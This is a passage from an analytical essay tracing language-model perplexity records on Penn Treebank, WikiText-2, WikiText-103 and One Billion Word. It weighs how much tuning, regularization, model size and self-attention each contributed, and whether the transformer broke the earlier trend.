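The weights π_k(c) also depend on the context. The logarithm of a sum does not split into a sum of logarithms, so the rank limit no longer applies. The change lowered AWD-LSTM's perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters (22 million). The direct output connection, introduced in August 2018, extended the idea by computing some of the distributions from intermediate layers. It reached 52.4 with a single model and 47.2 with an ensemble of five.

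Dynamic evaluation brought larger gains than any of these changes to the output. The method is legitimate because the model trains only on test text it has already predicted, but it gives the model more to learn from than one with fixed weights has. If a company's name appears in one paragraph, the updated model will assign it a higher probability in the next. The technique lowered AWD-LSTM's perplexity by 6.2 points, the mixture of softmaxes' by 6.8 and the Mogrifier's by 5.3. An LSTM with dynamic evaluation therefore beats Transformer-XL easily on Penn Treebank, but the comparison is uneven because Transformer-XL was evaluated without it.

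*Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) changed the recurrence. Before each ordinary LSTM update, the incoming word's vector and the LSTM's summary of the preceding words take turns rescaling each other for several rounds, so the word's representation already depends on its context when it enters the LSTM. The paper used the automated tuning procedure that Melis and colleagues had developed, including to set the number of rounds. Its score reflects both a better architecture and a great deal of tuning.

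### The 2017 tuning experiment

By 2017, several new recurrent designs had beaten the LSTM on Penn Treebank. Melis and colleagues, at DeepMind and Oxford, suspected that uneven tuning explained some of these results. Each group used its own code and had limited computing resources, and researchers tend to put more effort into their own designs than into the baseline.

Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM with the recurrent highway network and the NAS cell in a single framework. Every architecture was limited to either 10 or 24 million parameters, and tuning determined how to divide them between word vectors and recurrent weights. The architectures could all use the same kinds of dropout, apart from one kind that does not apply to highway networks. The comparison left out caches and dynamic evaluation, which would have lowered every model's perplexity without helping to compare the architectures.

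Google Vizier, an automated tuning service, then searched over the learning rate, the division of parameters, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three dropout rates, or four for deep LSTMs. Vizier fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts which untried combinations of settings are likely to beat the best result, and tests those next. Even with so few settings, the search took thousands of training runs to converge. The team selected models on the validation set and reported the selected models' test scores.

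| Architecture | Best earlier score at a similar size | Retuned, 10 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. With 10 million parameters it even beat the published 54-million-parameter NAS model, which had scored 62.4.

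Hyperparameter search accounted for most of this improvement, but not all of it. The retuned LSTM also had connections that carried each layer's output straight to the top, and it used weight tying and variational dropout, neither of which the 2014 LSTM had. WikiText-2, a corpus of about two million words from Wikipedia, provides a cleaner test. A single-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters scored 76.3 on it with the settings that had worked best on Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues tuned the same kind of model on WikiText-2, it scored 65.9, an improvement of 10.4 points. The gap between the LSTM and the NAS cell on that corpus, with both tuned, was only 3.9 points.

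Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models from different random starting points, which moved perplexity by about 0.4 on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. Much of this variation appeared even when the random seed stayed the same, because the processor did not always add numbers in the same order. The winning runs had validation scores about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, so luck had only a limited effect on the search. They concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 is a robust difference between models trained in this way. By that standard, Transformer-XL and the mixture of softmaxes are tied on Penn Treebank, and the LSTM of August 2018 is clearly ahead of both.

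Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, which gained 10.7 points from tuning while highway networks gained 3.2. They thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well, leaving less to gain. That explanation seems right for the NAS cell too, since its designers had used a grid search and similar regularization.

Few groups could run a search this large. Vizier took about 1,500 trials to tune the four-layer LSTM. Melis and colleagues estimated that a grid with five values for each of six settings would need nearly 8,000 trials to get within 3 points of the same result, but that estimate is too low, because such a grid has 15,625 combinations. Weak baselines, which can make any competent new architecture look like a breakthrough, continued to appear after 2017. OpenCodePapers lists a March 2018 comparison of convolutional and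 recurrent networks in which the LSTM scored 78.93, slightly worse than the LSTM of 2014 and more than 21 points behind AWD-LSTM.

### A check on WikiText-2

WikiText-2 is about twice the size of Penn Treebank and has a larger vocabulary. The best LSTM score with fixed weights was 87.7 in November 2016. Melis and colleagues reached 65.9 the following July, and AWD-LSTM reached 65.8 in August. The record then fell to 61.5 with the mixture of softmaxes in November 2017, 58.0 with the direct output connection in August 2018 and 55.1 with the Mogrifier in September 2019.

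The drop of almost 22 points in the eight months to July 2017 is far steeper than any that followed. It came from better regularization and tuning of LSTMs. The transformer paper appeared around the same time, but NLP-progress lists no transformer on WikiText-2.

Dynamic evaluation helps much more here than on Penn Treebank, lowering AWD-LSTM's perplexity from 65.8 to 44.3. Wikipedia articles tend to stay on one subject and repeat its names, and the larger vocabulary keeps more of those names as distinct words. With dynamic evaluation, the record fell from 40.7 in November 2017 to 38.6 in September 2019, so the slowdown after 2017 appears on this corpus too.

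### Why a million words favor regularization

The usual models on Penn Treebank have around 24 million parameters, or about 26 for every training word, so they can memorize much of the text. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022), which improved the Mogrifier's record to 47.9, trained its models for about 400 passes through the corpus. Long before the end of such a run, an unregularized model would be learning quirks of the training sentences and getting worse at predicting new text.

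Under these conditions, a model is limited mainly by how much general knowledge of English it can extract from the text without memorizing the rest, and extra capacity adds little. Going from 10 to 24 million parameters improved Melis and colleagues' best LSTM by only 1.3 points, while removing variational dropout worsened it by more than four times as much. They concluded that different recurrent cells have very similar capacity, and that the apparent differences come from how easily they train and how well researchers regularize them. On enwik8, where the training text has 90 million characters and regularization matters less, their LSTM and highway network tied at 1.30 bits per character.

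The transformer's advantages are hard to use on a corpus as small as the Penn Treebank. Parallel training helps little when there is no more text to process and larger models mostly overfit. Direct access to distant words could help, since the corpus keeps its sentences in order, but a million words contain few examples of any particular long-range relationship, so a model has little chance to learn which distant words matter.

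One reasonable objection to the January 2019 comparison is that nobody had tuned the transformer as thoroughly as Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM. In 2021, another group used an automated search to find dropout patterns for Transformer-XL, but OpenCodePapers gives the resulting test score as 54.9, no better than the original. The search covered only dropout, so a more thorough effort might have done better, but there is no sign that early users missed a large gain.

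The flat result on Penn Treebank does little to settle whether the transformer caused a sharp break in language modeling or was one improvement among many. Both views are compatible with it, and there could still have been a large break on a corpus a hundred times the size. The result does count against the narrower idea that the transformer was better at learning from a small amount of text. If that had been its main strength, Transformer-XL should have beaten the LSTMs on Penn Treebank.

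## WikiText-103 perplexity from LSTMs to Transformer-XL

The transformer did bring a large drop in perplexity on WikiText-103, which has about a hundred times as many training words as Penn Treebank. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) released the WikiText corpora in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, partly to test how well language models use longer contexts. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *Transformer-XL* that WikiText-103 articles average 3,600 words, so a model with direct access to distant words has a lot of earlier text to use.

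The drop in WikiText-103 perplexity came in September 2018, 15 months after the transformer paper, when *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018) reported a score of 20.5. The oldest LSTM score on the corpus, from December 2016, is 48.7. Recurrent models improved a great deal in between, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which recurrent model is used as the baseline.

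### The series from 2016 to early 2019

The table gives test perplexities for single models trained only on WikiText-103, dated by first posting. The last column covers models that used a cache or dynamic evaluation.

| First posted | System | Parameters (millions) | Fixed weights | With adaptation to test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2016 | LSTM, 1,024 units | – | 48.7 | 40.8 |
| Dec. 2016 | Gated convolutions, 8 layers | – | 44.9 | – |
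| Dec. 2016 | Gated convolutions, 14 layers | 229 | 37.2 | – |
| March 2018 | QRNN | 151 | 33.0 | – |
| March 2018 | LSTM, 2,048 units | 548 or more | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| March 2018 | The same LSTM with Hebbian softmax | 548 or more | 34.3 | 29.2 |
| June 2018 | Relational Memory Core | – | about 31.6 | – |
| Sept. 2018 | Adaptive-input transformer | 247 | 20.5 (later 18.7) | – |
| Oct. 2018 | Trellis network | – | about 29.2 | – |
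| Jan. 2019 | Transformer-XL, standard | 151 | 24.0 | – |
| Jan. 2019 | Transformer-XL, large | 257 | 18.3 | – |

The LSTM that scored 48.7 was a baseline. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, trained it to show what a cache could add. Their cache stores the network's summary vector h_i at each past position, along with the word that came next. To predict the word after position t, it compares the current summary with the stored ones and gives each word w a probability proportional to

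Σ exp(θ h_t · h_i), summed over the past positions i that w followed

where θ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. The model then mixes these probabilities with its ordinary predictions. With 2,000 stored positions, the cache lowered perplexity to 40.8.

This resembles self-attention, with h_t as the query and the stored vectors as keys, but training never adjusts the lookup. A transformer can learn similar lookups in every layer, which may explain why a cache helped transformers less. In *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), a cache lowered a transformer's perplexity only from 16.12 to 15.79, although that model already had a separate memory of its training text.

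In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) replaced recurrence with convolutions, as ByteNet had done in translation. An eight-layer network trained on one GPU reached a perplexity of 44.9, and a 14-layer network trained on four GPUs reached 37.2. The 37.2 figure appears in the 2017 conference version and may date from some months after the paper was first posted.

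In March 2018, Merity, Keskar and Socher, the team behind AWD-LSTM, reached a perplexity of 33.0 in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*. They used a quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), which does most of its computation in convolutions and runs only a light update sequentially. It processed each batch three times as fast as an LSTM, and training took 12 hours on one GPU.

Rae, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Parametric Learning with Activation Memorization*, tried 96 LSTM configurations. The best, a single layer of 2,048 units, scored 36.4, which is 12 points better than the LSTM of 2016. They then changed how the model learns rare words. Gradient descent moves a word's output vector a little at a time, so a word that seldom occurs ends up with a poor vector. Their Hebbian softmax also copies part of the network's current summary, h, into the vector:

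new θ_w = λh + (1 − λ)θ′_w

Here θ′_w is the word's vector after the ordinary gradient step. The weight λ shrinks as the word recurs and drops to zero after 500 occurrences. Perplexity fell from 9,700 to 5,200 on words that occur fewer than 100 times in the training text, and stayed at 12.1 on the most common words. Adding a cache and a second method of adapting at test time brought overall perplexity down to 29.2, the record until the transformer arrived.

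The last recurrent model before the transformer on this benchmark, introduced in *Relational recurrent neural networks* (Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues, 2018), already used the transformer's multi-head attention to exchange information between its memories. *Trellis Networks for Sequence Modeling* (2018) reports a result 7.6% better than this model and 11.5% better than the QRNN. That puts perplexity at about 31.6 for the relational network, the best recurrent model with fixed weights in mid-2018, and about 29.2 for the trellis network.

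### Years ahead, from two baselines

The loss fell by 0.87 nats between the LSTM of December 2016 and the transformer of September 2018. Recurrent models had achieved half of that reduction by June 2018, so an analyst who compares the transformer directly with the 2016 LSTM credits it with twice its gain over the best recurrent model of the time.

Turning the gain into years requires an earlier pace. The best score with fixed weights went from 37.2 in December 2016 to 31.6 in June 2018, or 0.109 nats a year. Penn Treebank had improved at nearly the same rate before November 2016. AI Impacts' method then gives these leads:

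| Baseline | Gain to 20.5 (nats) | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Dec. 2016 (48.7) | 0.865 | 7.96 | 1.75 | 6.2 |
| Relational Memory Core, June 2018 (31.6) | 0.433 | 3.98 | 0.25 | 3.7 |

The stale baseline adds 2.5 years, or 40% of the apparent lead.

A weak baseline can also make the transformer's lead look too small. Starting the trend at the 2016 LSTM instead of the gated convolutions raises the earlier pace of improvement to 0.288 nats a year. The transformer is then only 1.25 years ahead, measured from either baseline, because both lie on the trend line. But much of that early progress was catching up. Gated convolutions had reached a perplexity of 37.2 when the published LSTM stood at 48.7, and Rae and colleagues later got an LSTM to 36.4 with more units and better settings.

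The 3.7-year lead is also uncertain. If the perplexity of 37.2 dates from June 2017, the earlier pace was 0.163 nats a year and the lead falls to 2.4 years. If the adapted LSTM's perplexity of 29.2 counts as the last record, the lead is 1.3 years, but this compares an LSTM that learns from the test text with a transformer that does not.

The transformer is more than a year ahead of every version of the trend, which was not true of single models on WMT 2014. The raw gains, which don't depend on an assumed curve, also show faster improvement. The best fixed-weights score improved by 0.16 nats in the 18 months to June 2018 and by 0.43 nats in the next three months.

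### Adaptive input embeddings

WikiText-103 has a vocabulary of 267,735 words, so a single word table with 1,024 numbers per word would have 274 million parameters, more than Baevski and Auli's whole model. Most of those parameters would describe rare words, which have few examples in the training text, so the model could easily overfit them.

Baevski and Auli sorted the vocabulary by frequency and divided it into three bands. Each of the 20,000 most common words has a vector of 1,024 numbers, each of the next 40,000 has a vector of 256, and each of the remaining 200,000 or so has a vector of 64. The model looks up each input word's vector in the table for its band, then multiplies it by a matrix to produce a vector of the common length, 1,024. Together the three tables have about 44 million parameters.

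An existing technique, the adaptive softmax, does much the same for the output. The model first assigns probabilities to the common words and to each rare band as a whole. For a rare word w in context c, it then computes

P(w | c) = P(band | c) × P(w | band, c)

which saves time because most words need only the first step. With the same bands at both ends, the input and output can share most of their parameters.

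To find out how much this mattered, Baevski and Auli trained the same 16-layer attention network with different word tables, for the same number of updates:

| Input and output | Parameters (millions) | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tables, separate | 477 | 24.92 |
| Word pieces, shared table | 236 | 23.45 |
| Ordinary tables, shared | 340 | 23.38 |
| Ordinary input, adaptive output | 263 | 22.18 |
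| Input built from characters, adaptive output | 266 | 21.79 |
| Adaptive input and output, separate | 291 | 21.74 |
| Adaptive input and output, shared | 247 | 20.51 |

The choice of tables changes perplexity by up to 4.4 points, but even the worst version beats every recurrent model in the series. With separate ordinary tables, the transformer keeps 55% of its lead over the Relational Memory Core, measured in nats, and with shared ones it keeps 70%. Both versions are considerably larger than the adaptive model, so the comparison does not hold size fixed.

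Baevski and Auli also tested their transformer with the QRNN's word tables, which use the adaptive softmax but give rare words full-length vectors. Its validation perplexity was 25.5, compared with 32.0 for the QRNN and 19.8 for the transformer with adaptive inputs. Measured in log perplexity, a little under half of the transformer's lead over the QRNN remains. This may understate the transformer's advantage, because the same network scored 22.6 with an ordinary shared table.

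Small changes in training could affect perplexity as much as the choice of tables. Raising dropout from 0.3 to 0.4 in the version with ordinary shared tables worsened validation perplexity from 22.6 to 28.3. Adding dropout to the rare-word bands of the adaptive softmax improved validation perplexity from 24.7 to 21.2.

### How context length changed the score

The transformer behind the 20.5 processed text in separate blocks of up to 512 words. It predicted the first word of each block with no context and the second with only one word. Baevski and Auli later tested what happens when the model can read some earlier text before the words that count toward the score:

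| Training block (words) | Earlier text at test time (words) | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | None | 20.51 |
| 512 | 480 | 19.03 |
| 2,048 | None | 19.53 |
| 2,048 | 1,536 | 18.88 |
| 3,072 | None | 19.34 |
| 3,072 | 2,560 | 18.70 |

The first two rows use the same trained model, so the 1.5-point improvement between them came from a fairer way of testing it, and the record score of 20.5 in 2018 understated how good the model was. Training on blocks six times as long lowered perplexity by only another 0.3 points.

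This also affects the next record, the improvement from 20.5 to 18.3 reported in Google Research's *Transformer-XL* paper. The earlier transformer reached 18.7 in Baevski and Auli's revised paper, so when both models have ample context, the gap between them is only 0.4 points at similar model sizes. The large improvement on WikiText-103 came with the first transformer, and Transformer-XL added a small one.

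The pace of improvement after the jump does not look very different from the pace before it, so the jump looks more like a one-time gain than a lasting change in speed. The loss fell at about 0.15 nats a year between Transformer-XL's perplexity of 18.3 in January 2019 and the 16.12 that *Generalization through Memorization* reported that November. However, ten months is too short a period to establish a slope, and the comparison leaves out systems such as GPT-2 and Megatron-LM, which trained on outside text.

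### Segment recurrence and relative positions

Transformer-XL addresses the missing context at the start of each block in both training and testing. It still divides the text into segments, but it keeps the vectors that each layer computed for the previous segment. When layer n processes the new segment, it joins the stored vectors from the layer below with that layer's new ones. It computes keys and values from the joined set, but queries only from the new vectors. A word near the start of the new segment can therefore attend to words before the boundary.

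Training does not backpropagate through the stored vectors, which keeps the computation manageable. The context still grows with depth, because a stored vector from a middle layer already contains information from the segment before it. A network with N layers and segments of L words can therefore use text up to about N × L words back.

Reuse creates a problem with word order. The original transformer adds a vector to each word to mark its position in the segment, and the fifth word of the old segment would carry the same mark as the fifth word of the new one. Dai and colleagues removed these marks and put distance into the attention score instead. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the score becomes

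A_ij = q_i · k_j + q_i · r_{i−j} + u · k_j + v · r_{i−j}

Here k_j is a key computed from the word's content, and r_{i−j} is a key that depends only on the distance between the two positions. The first term measures how well the words match, and the second adjusts the score for distance, depending on the query word. The vectors u and v are learned and shared by all queries, so the last two terms weight particular words and distances the same way for every query. The distance patterns behind r come from a fixed formula, so the model can handle longer distances at test time than in training. On WikiText-103 the attention length was 384 words in training and 1,600 in testing.

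Storing vectors also makes testing much faster. To give every prediction a full window of context, an ordinary transformer must move the window forward one position at a time and recompute everything in it. Dai and colleagues found this up to 1,874 times slower than reusing stored vectors at an attention length of 3,800.

The Transformer-XL ablations on WikiText-103 used a model with 128 million parameters and training segments of 128 words. The reported perplexities are probably validation scores, since the same list gives 23.1 for the 151-million-parameter model, which scored 24.0 on the test set.

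| Recurrence | Positions | Loss counted on | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | New relative scheme | Whole segment | 26.77 |
| Yes | Older relative scheme | Whole segment | 27.94 |
| No | New relative scheme | Whole segment | 29.02 |
| No | New relative scheme | Second half | 30.10 |
| No | Original transformer's positions | Second half | 30.97 |

With everything else fixed, recurrence lowered perplexity by 2.3 points. The new position scheme lowered it by 0.9 points compared with the original transformer's scheme in models without recurrence, and by 1.2 points compared with an older relative scheme in models with recurrence.

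The bottom row is the most relevant to whether there was a break in the trend. A plain transformer with a 128-word window scored 31.0, hardly better than the QRNN's validation score of 32.0. The larger Transformer-XL beat it by 3.7 points, more than 18% extra parameters would normally bring, but the plain transformer's training settings may also have been weaker. Even so, its result was nothing like the jump of September 2018.

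A test of how much context each model can use supports this reading. Dai and colleagues lengthened the context until adding more words no longer improved predictions meaningfully. For the hardest tenth of predictions, this limit was about 900 words for the standard Transformer-XL, 500 for a QRNN and 400 for an LSTM, all with the same parameter budget. Among the smaller models, it was 700 for Transformer-XL, 300 for Transformer-XL without recurrence, and 128 for a plain transformer, which was the full length of its window.

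### Model size and training effort

The standard Transformer-XL has 151 million parameters, the same as the QRNN, and it lowered test perplexity from 33.0 to 24.0. Measured in nats, that is 54% of the large Transformer-XL's gain over the QRNN. The rest came with the larger model. Transformer-XL also used Baevski and Auli's adaptive inputs, so the equal-size gain reflects better word embeddings as well as the architecture.

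A lack of parameters does not explain why recurrent models lagged. Rae and colleagues' LSTM has a 2,048-number output vector for each word in the vocabulary, for a total of 548 million parameters before counting the recurrent layer. Its perplexity was 36.4, far worse than that of a Transformer-XL with little more than a quarter as many parameters.

The models differed even more in amount of training than in size. Baevski and Auli's transformer reached a perplexity of 20.5 after 30 hours on eight GPUs, or 240 GPU-hours, while the QRNN trained for 12 GPU-hours. The transformer made about 180 passes through the corpus, compared with 14 for the QRNN. The QRNN would probably have improved with a longer run and more careful tuning, but a longer run alone might not have helped, since Rae and colleagues trained their LSTM for about 90 passes and its perplexity was still worse than the QRNN's.

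### A 2003 design with modern training

Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, studied the same question by applying modern training methods to an architecture from 2003. The model joins the vectors of the last five words end to end and passes them through one hidden layer to predict the next word. It uses neither recurrence nor attention.

Sun and Iyyer made the network deeper and wider and extended its window to 15 words. They trained it with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and used dropout and layer normalization. They also added residual connections, which carry each layer's input around the layer and make deep networks much easier to train. Finally, they gave the model a crude view of earlier text by using learned weights to combine the vectors of words outside the window. All these scores are on the validation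 set:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design, original size | 32 | 216.0 |
| 2003 design, enlarged | 221 | 128.2 |
| Modernized, 1 layer | 123 | 52.8 |
| Modernized, 4 layers | 128 | 38.3 |
| Modernized, 16 layers | 148 | 31.7 |
| Transformer | 148 | 25.0 |

Measured in nats, the modernized model closes 89% of the gap between the original design and the transformer. Without the summary of earlier text, its perplexity is 41.9, so depth, width, the longer window and better training account for 76% of the gap and the summary for 13%. Self-attention accounts for the remaining 11%. If the comparison starts from the enlarged version of the old design instead, self-attention's share rises to 15%.

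These percentages do not divide neatly among the techniques, because the techniques depend on one another. Without residual connections, the 16-layer model had a perplexity of 660, three times that of the shallow original, and with plain gradient descent instead of Adam it had 418.5. Depth helped only after researchers had learned to train deep networks, when going from one layer to 16 lowered perplexity from 52.8 to 31.7 with only a fifth more parameters.

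Comparing with 2003 also overstates the gains from training practice, since the LSTMs and QRNNs of 2018 already had many of these improvements and are a more useful comparison. On the test set, the modernized feed-forward network scored 32.9, level with the QRNN at nearly the same size. The transformer, trained in the same study, scored 26.1. Its advantage of 0.23 nats is about half of Baevski and Auli's lead over the best recurrent model of mid-2018, and equals roughly two years of progress at the pace that preceded it. Sun and Iyyer did not modernize an LSTM in the same way, and doing so might have narrowed the gap further.

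Most of the transformer's remaining advantage came from distant words. When Sun and Iyyer limited both architectures to the same short context and removed the summary of earlier text, the feed-forward network beat the transformer when the context was shorter than about 20 words. With longer contexts, its perplexity leveled off near 40, while the transformer's kept falling. The same pattern appeared on LAMBADA, a test made of passages whose last word people can guess only from the wider context. The full feed-forward model got 0.4% of those words right and the transformer 30.6%. On ordinary passages from the same source, which do not require the wider context, the feed-forward model scored 30.5% and the transformer 35.8%.

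## One Billion Word perplexity from large LSTMs to transformers

The first transformer to set a single-model record on One Billion Word lowered the loss by 0.15 nats, compared with 0.43 on WikiText-103. A smaller gain is what we would expect if the transformer's advantage on WikiText-103 came mostly from distant words, because a model has no distant words to use on One Billion Word.

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced the benchmark. Chelba and colleagues removed duplicate sentences from already shuffled English news text, which cut it from 2.9 billion words to 0.83 billion. The test sentences are a random sample from the same pool, so reports of a single event can appear in both the training and the test text.

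### The series from 2013 to 2019

An n-gram model predicts a word from counts of how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in the training text. Smoothing reserves some probability for sequences that never occurred. A smoothed 5-gram model was the standard baseline in 2013, and a recurrent network with added n-gram features was the best single model.

The table gives test perplexities, except for Mesh-TensorFlow, whose perplexity is from the validation set. The K40 is an older Nvidia GPU, the V100 is a newer one, and TPUs are Google's own processors.

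| First posted | System | Parameters (billions) | Training | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2013 | Smoothed 5-gram | 1.8 | 3 hours, 100 CPUs | 67.6 | – |
| Dec. 2013 | Recurrent network with n-gram features | 20 | 10 days, 24 CPUs | 51.3 | 43.8 |
| Feb. 2016 | Two-layer LSTM | 1.04 | 3 weeks, 32 K40s | 30.0 | 23.7 |
| Dec. 2016 | Gated convolutions | 0.43 | – | 31.9 | – |
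| Jan. 2017 | LSTM with mixture of experts | 6.0 | 47 hours, 32 K40s | 28.0 | – |
| Sept. 2018 | Adaptive-input transformer | 0.47 | 72 hours, 64 V100s | 24.1 (later 23.9) | – |
| Sept. 2018, revised | The same, larger | 1.03 | 145 hours, 64 V100s | 23.7 (later 23.0) | – |
| Nov. 2018 | Mesh-TensorFlow transformer | 4.9 | 13 hours, 512 TPU cores | 24.0 (23.5 rescaled) | – |
| Jan. 2019 | Transformer-XL | 0.8 | – | 21.8 | – |

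The largest improvement came from LSTMs, when Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, lowered the single-model perplexity record from 51.3 to 30.0. Their main obstacle was the vocabulary, because an ordinary softmax scores all 793,471 words at every position. During training they scored only the correct word and a shared random sample of 8,192 others, adjusted each score for how often the sampling would draw that word, and trained the model to pick out the correct one. This cut the output layer's computation by a factor of about 100.

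They also built each input word's vector from its spelling, which cut the input table from 820 million parameters to 72 million and improved perplexity from 30.6 to 30.0. Most of the remaining parameters are in the output table, and the LSTM layers have about 151 million.

A much smaller LSTM beat the 2013 record after two hours of training on the same 32 GPUs. So anyone with the hardware and an efficient enough softmax could probably have achieved a good part of the 21-point improvement, and the steep early trend reflects weak baselines as much as the pace of new ideas.

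### More parameters for the same arithmetic

The next single-model record kept the LSTMs and put a very large layer between them. The mixture-of-experts layer introduced by Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a gating network that chooses a few of them for each word. Its output for an input x is

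y = Σ_i G(x)_i E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)_i is its weight. The gating network scores every expert, adds some random noise, keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity. After a softmax, the rejected experts have weights of exactly zero, and the computer can skip them.

In one set of experiments, each expert had about a million parameters, and the model used four experts for each word. Going from 4 experts to 4,096 increased the parameters outside the word tables from 8.4 million to 4.3 billion, but multiply-and-add operations per word only rose from 8.4 million to 8.9 million. Perplexity fell from 45.0 to 34.1.

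Without correction, the gating network tends to choose the same few experts, which then train faster and get chosen even more often. Shazeer and colleagues added penalties for uneven use, which lowered a 256-expert model's perplexity from 39.8 to about 35.6. Each expert also receives only a small share of the words in a batch, while GPUs work best on large batches, so the group pooled words from all its GPUs. It also ran the LSTM layer below over the whole passage before sending every position through the experts together.

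That last step works only because the experts are outside the recurrence. An expert inside the LSTM could not run until the output at the previous word was ready. The 2017 record therefore came from enlarging the part of a recurrent model that could process positions in parallel, as every layer of a transformer can.

The record mixture-of-experts model performed 143 million operations per word, slightly fewer than the big LSTM's 151 million. After ten passes through the data, the mixture of experts had a perplexity of 28.0 and the LSTM 34.7. The LSTM reached 30.6 after 100 passes. With the same proportional improvement, the mixture of experts would have reached about 24.7, close to the first transformer record. It would probably have improved less, since it already needed heavy dropout at ten passes. Still, recurrent models in 2017 may have been able to reach a perplexity below 28.0.

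### The first transformers

*Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (August 2018) reports an early transformer result. Because the model predicts bytes, the paper converts its loss to perplexity per word, multiplying the probabilities of a word's bytes to get the probability of the word. The model's perplexity was much higher than that of the word-level models.

The adaptive-input transformer set a new single-model record the following month. Baevski and Auli trained it on separate sentences, so it had no context from earlier sentences. With the same number of updates for each model size, perplexity improved from 25.2 with 331 million parameters to 23.0 with 1.03 billion.

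*Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018) describes software for dividing one model among many processors. It reports on a 4.9-billion-parameter transformer trained with each batch split 16 ways and the model split 32 ways. The transformer's perplexity was 24.0, or 23.5 after multiplying the scores that enter the softmax by 0.9, which makes the predictions less confident. This improvement suggests the model was overfitting. The paper claims the best published result, but it compares its validation score with other groups' test scores.

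This model used about 33 times as much computation as the mixture of experts, even though both made ten passes through the data. At the reported speed of 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 13 hours of training comes to 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 8.4 × 10¹⁸ for the mixture of experts by the same calculation. Noam Shazeer worked on the large LSTMs, the mixture of experts, the transformer and Mesh-TensorFlow, so part of this series reflects one group of researchers learning to train bigger models on more hardware.

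Transformer-XL's perplexity of 21.8 was a larger improvement, but it was only slightly better than Baevski and Auli's model at equal size. With 0.46 billion parameters, Transformer-XL scored 23.5, compared with 23.9 for Baevski and Auli's model in their revised paper.

### The pace before and after September 2018

| Period | Single-model record | Fall in loss per year (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2013 to Feb. 2016 | 51.3 to 30.0 | 0.25 |
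| Feb. 2016 to Jan. 2017 | 30.0 to 28.0 | 0.08 |
| Jan. 2017 to Sept. 2018 | 28.0 to 24.1 | 0.09 |
| Sept. 2018 to Jan. 2019 | 24.1 to 21.8 | 0.30 |

By AI Impacts' method, the first transformer record was 0.9 years behind the trend of 2013 to 2017, but 0.3 years ahead if the trend starts with the large LSTMs. The results differ because the longer trend includes the 2016 improvement as part of the normal pace, while the shorter one excludes it as a one-time catch-up. Neither starting point gives a lead as long as the one on WikiText-103.

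The faster improvement in the last row covers only four months, and the pace did not continue. In July 2021, *H-Transformer-1D* still named Transformer-XL as the previous best. If Transformer-XL's perplexity of 21.8 was the record until then, the loss fell by only 0.04 nats a year between the first transformer record and July 2021. *H-Transformer-1D* claims a lower perplexity with a fifth of Transformer-XL's parameters. That claim holds only if its perplexity is per word, since averaging over pieces of words gives a lower number.

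An incomplete list can make the transformer's arrival look more dramatic. NLP-progress leaves out the mixture-of-experts model, so its single-model record goes straight from a perplexity of 30.0 to 24.1. This raises the apparent gain from 0.15 nats to 0.22.

### Single models and ensembles

In February 2016, Jozefowicz and colleagues had already reached a perplexity of 26.1 with an ensemble of ten LSTMs, and 23.7 after adding a model based on skip-grams, which are word sequences with gaps. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) had introduced this kind of model.

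If ensembles are counted, the first adaptive-input transformer did not set a record. The earliest score below the previous record of 23.7 is Mesh-TensorFlow's rescaled 23.5, on validation data, and the first clear improvement is Transformer-XL's. The overall record fell by 0.28 nats a year from December 2013 to February 2016, then almost ten times more slowly, by 0.03 nats a year, until January 2019. On this count, the transformer brought a modest gain after nearly three years without improvement.

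The single-model series is better for comparing architectures, because the ensemble used at least 43 billion parameters and combined two very different kinds of model. NLP-progress lists no transformer ensemble to compare it with. But the result does show that an ensemble of that size could reach a perplexity below 24 without self-attention.

### Was capacity the limit?

One explanation for the small break is that One Billion Word mainly rewards capacity, the room a model has to store words, phrases and facts. Any architecture would then improve as it grew, and a better way of handling context would add little. Several groups varied the size of their models:

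| Change | Perplexity | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM layers enlarged from 9.4 to 151 million parameters | 43.7 to 30.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 experts increased to 4,096, with nearly equal arithmetic | 45.0 to 34.1 | 0.28 |
| Arithmetic increased 16-fold, with over 4 billion parameters throughout | 34.1 to 28.0 | 0.20 |
| Mesh-TensorFlow transformer enlarged from 0.14 to 4.9 billion parameters (validation) | 35.0 to 24.0 | 0.38 |

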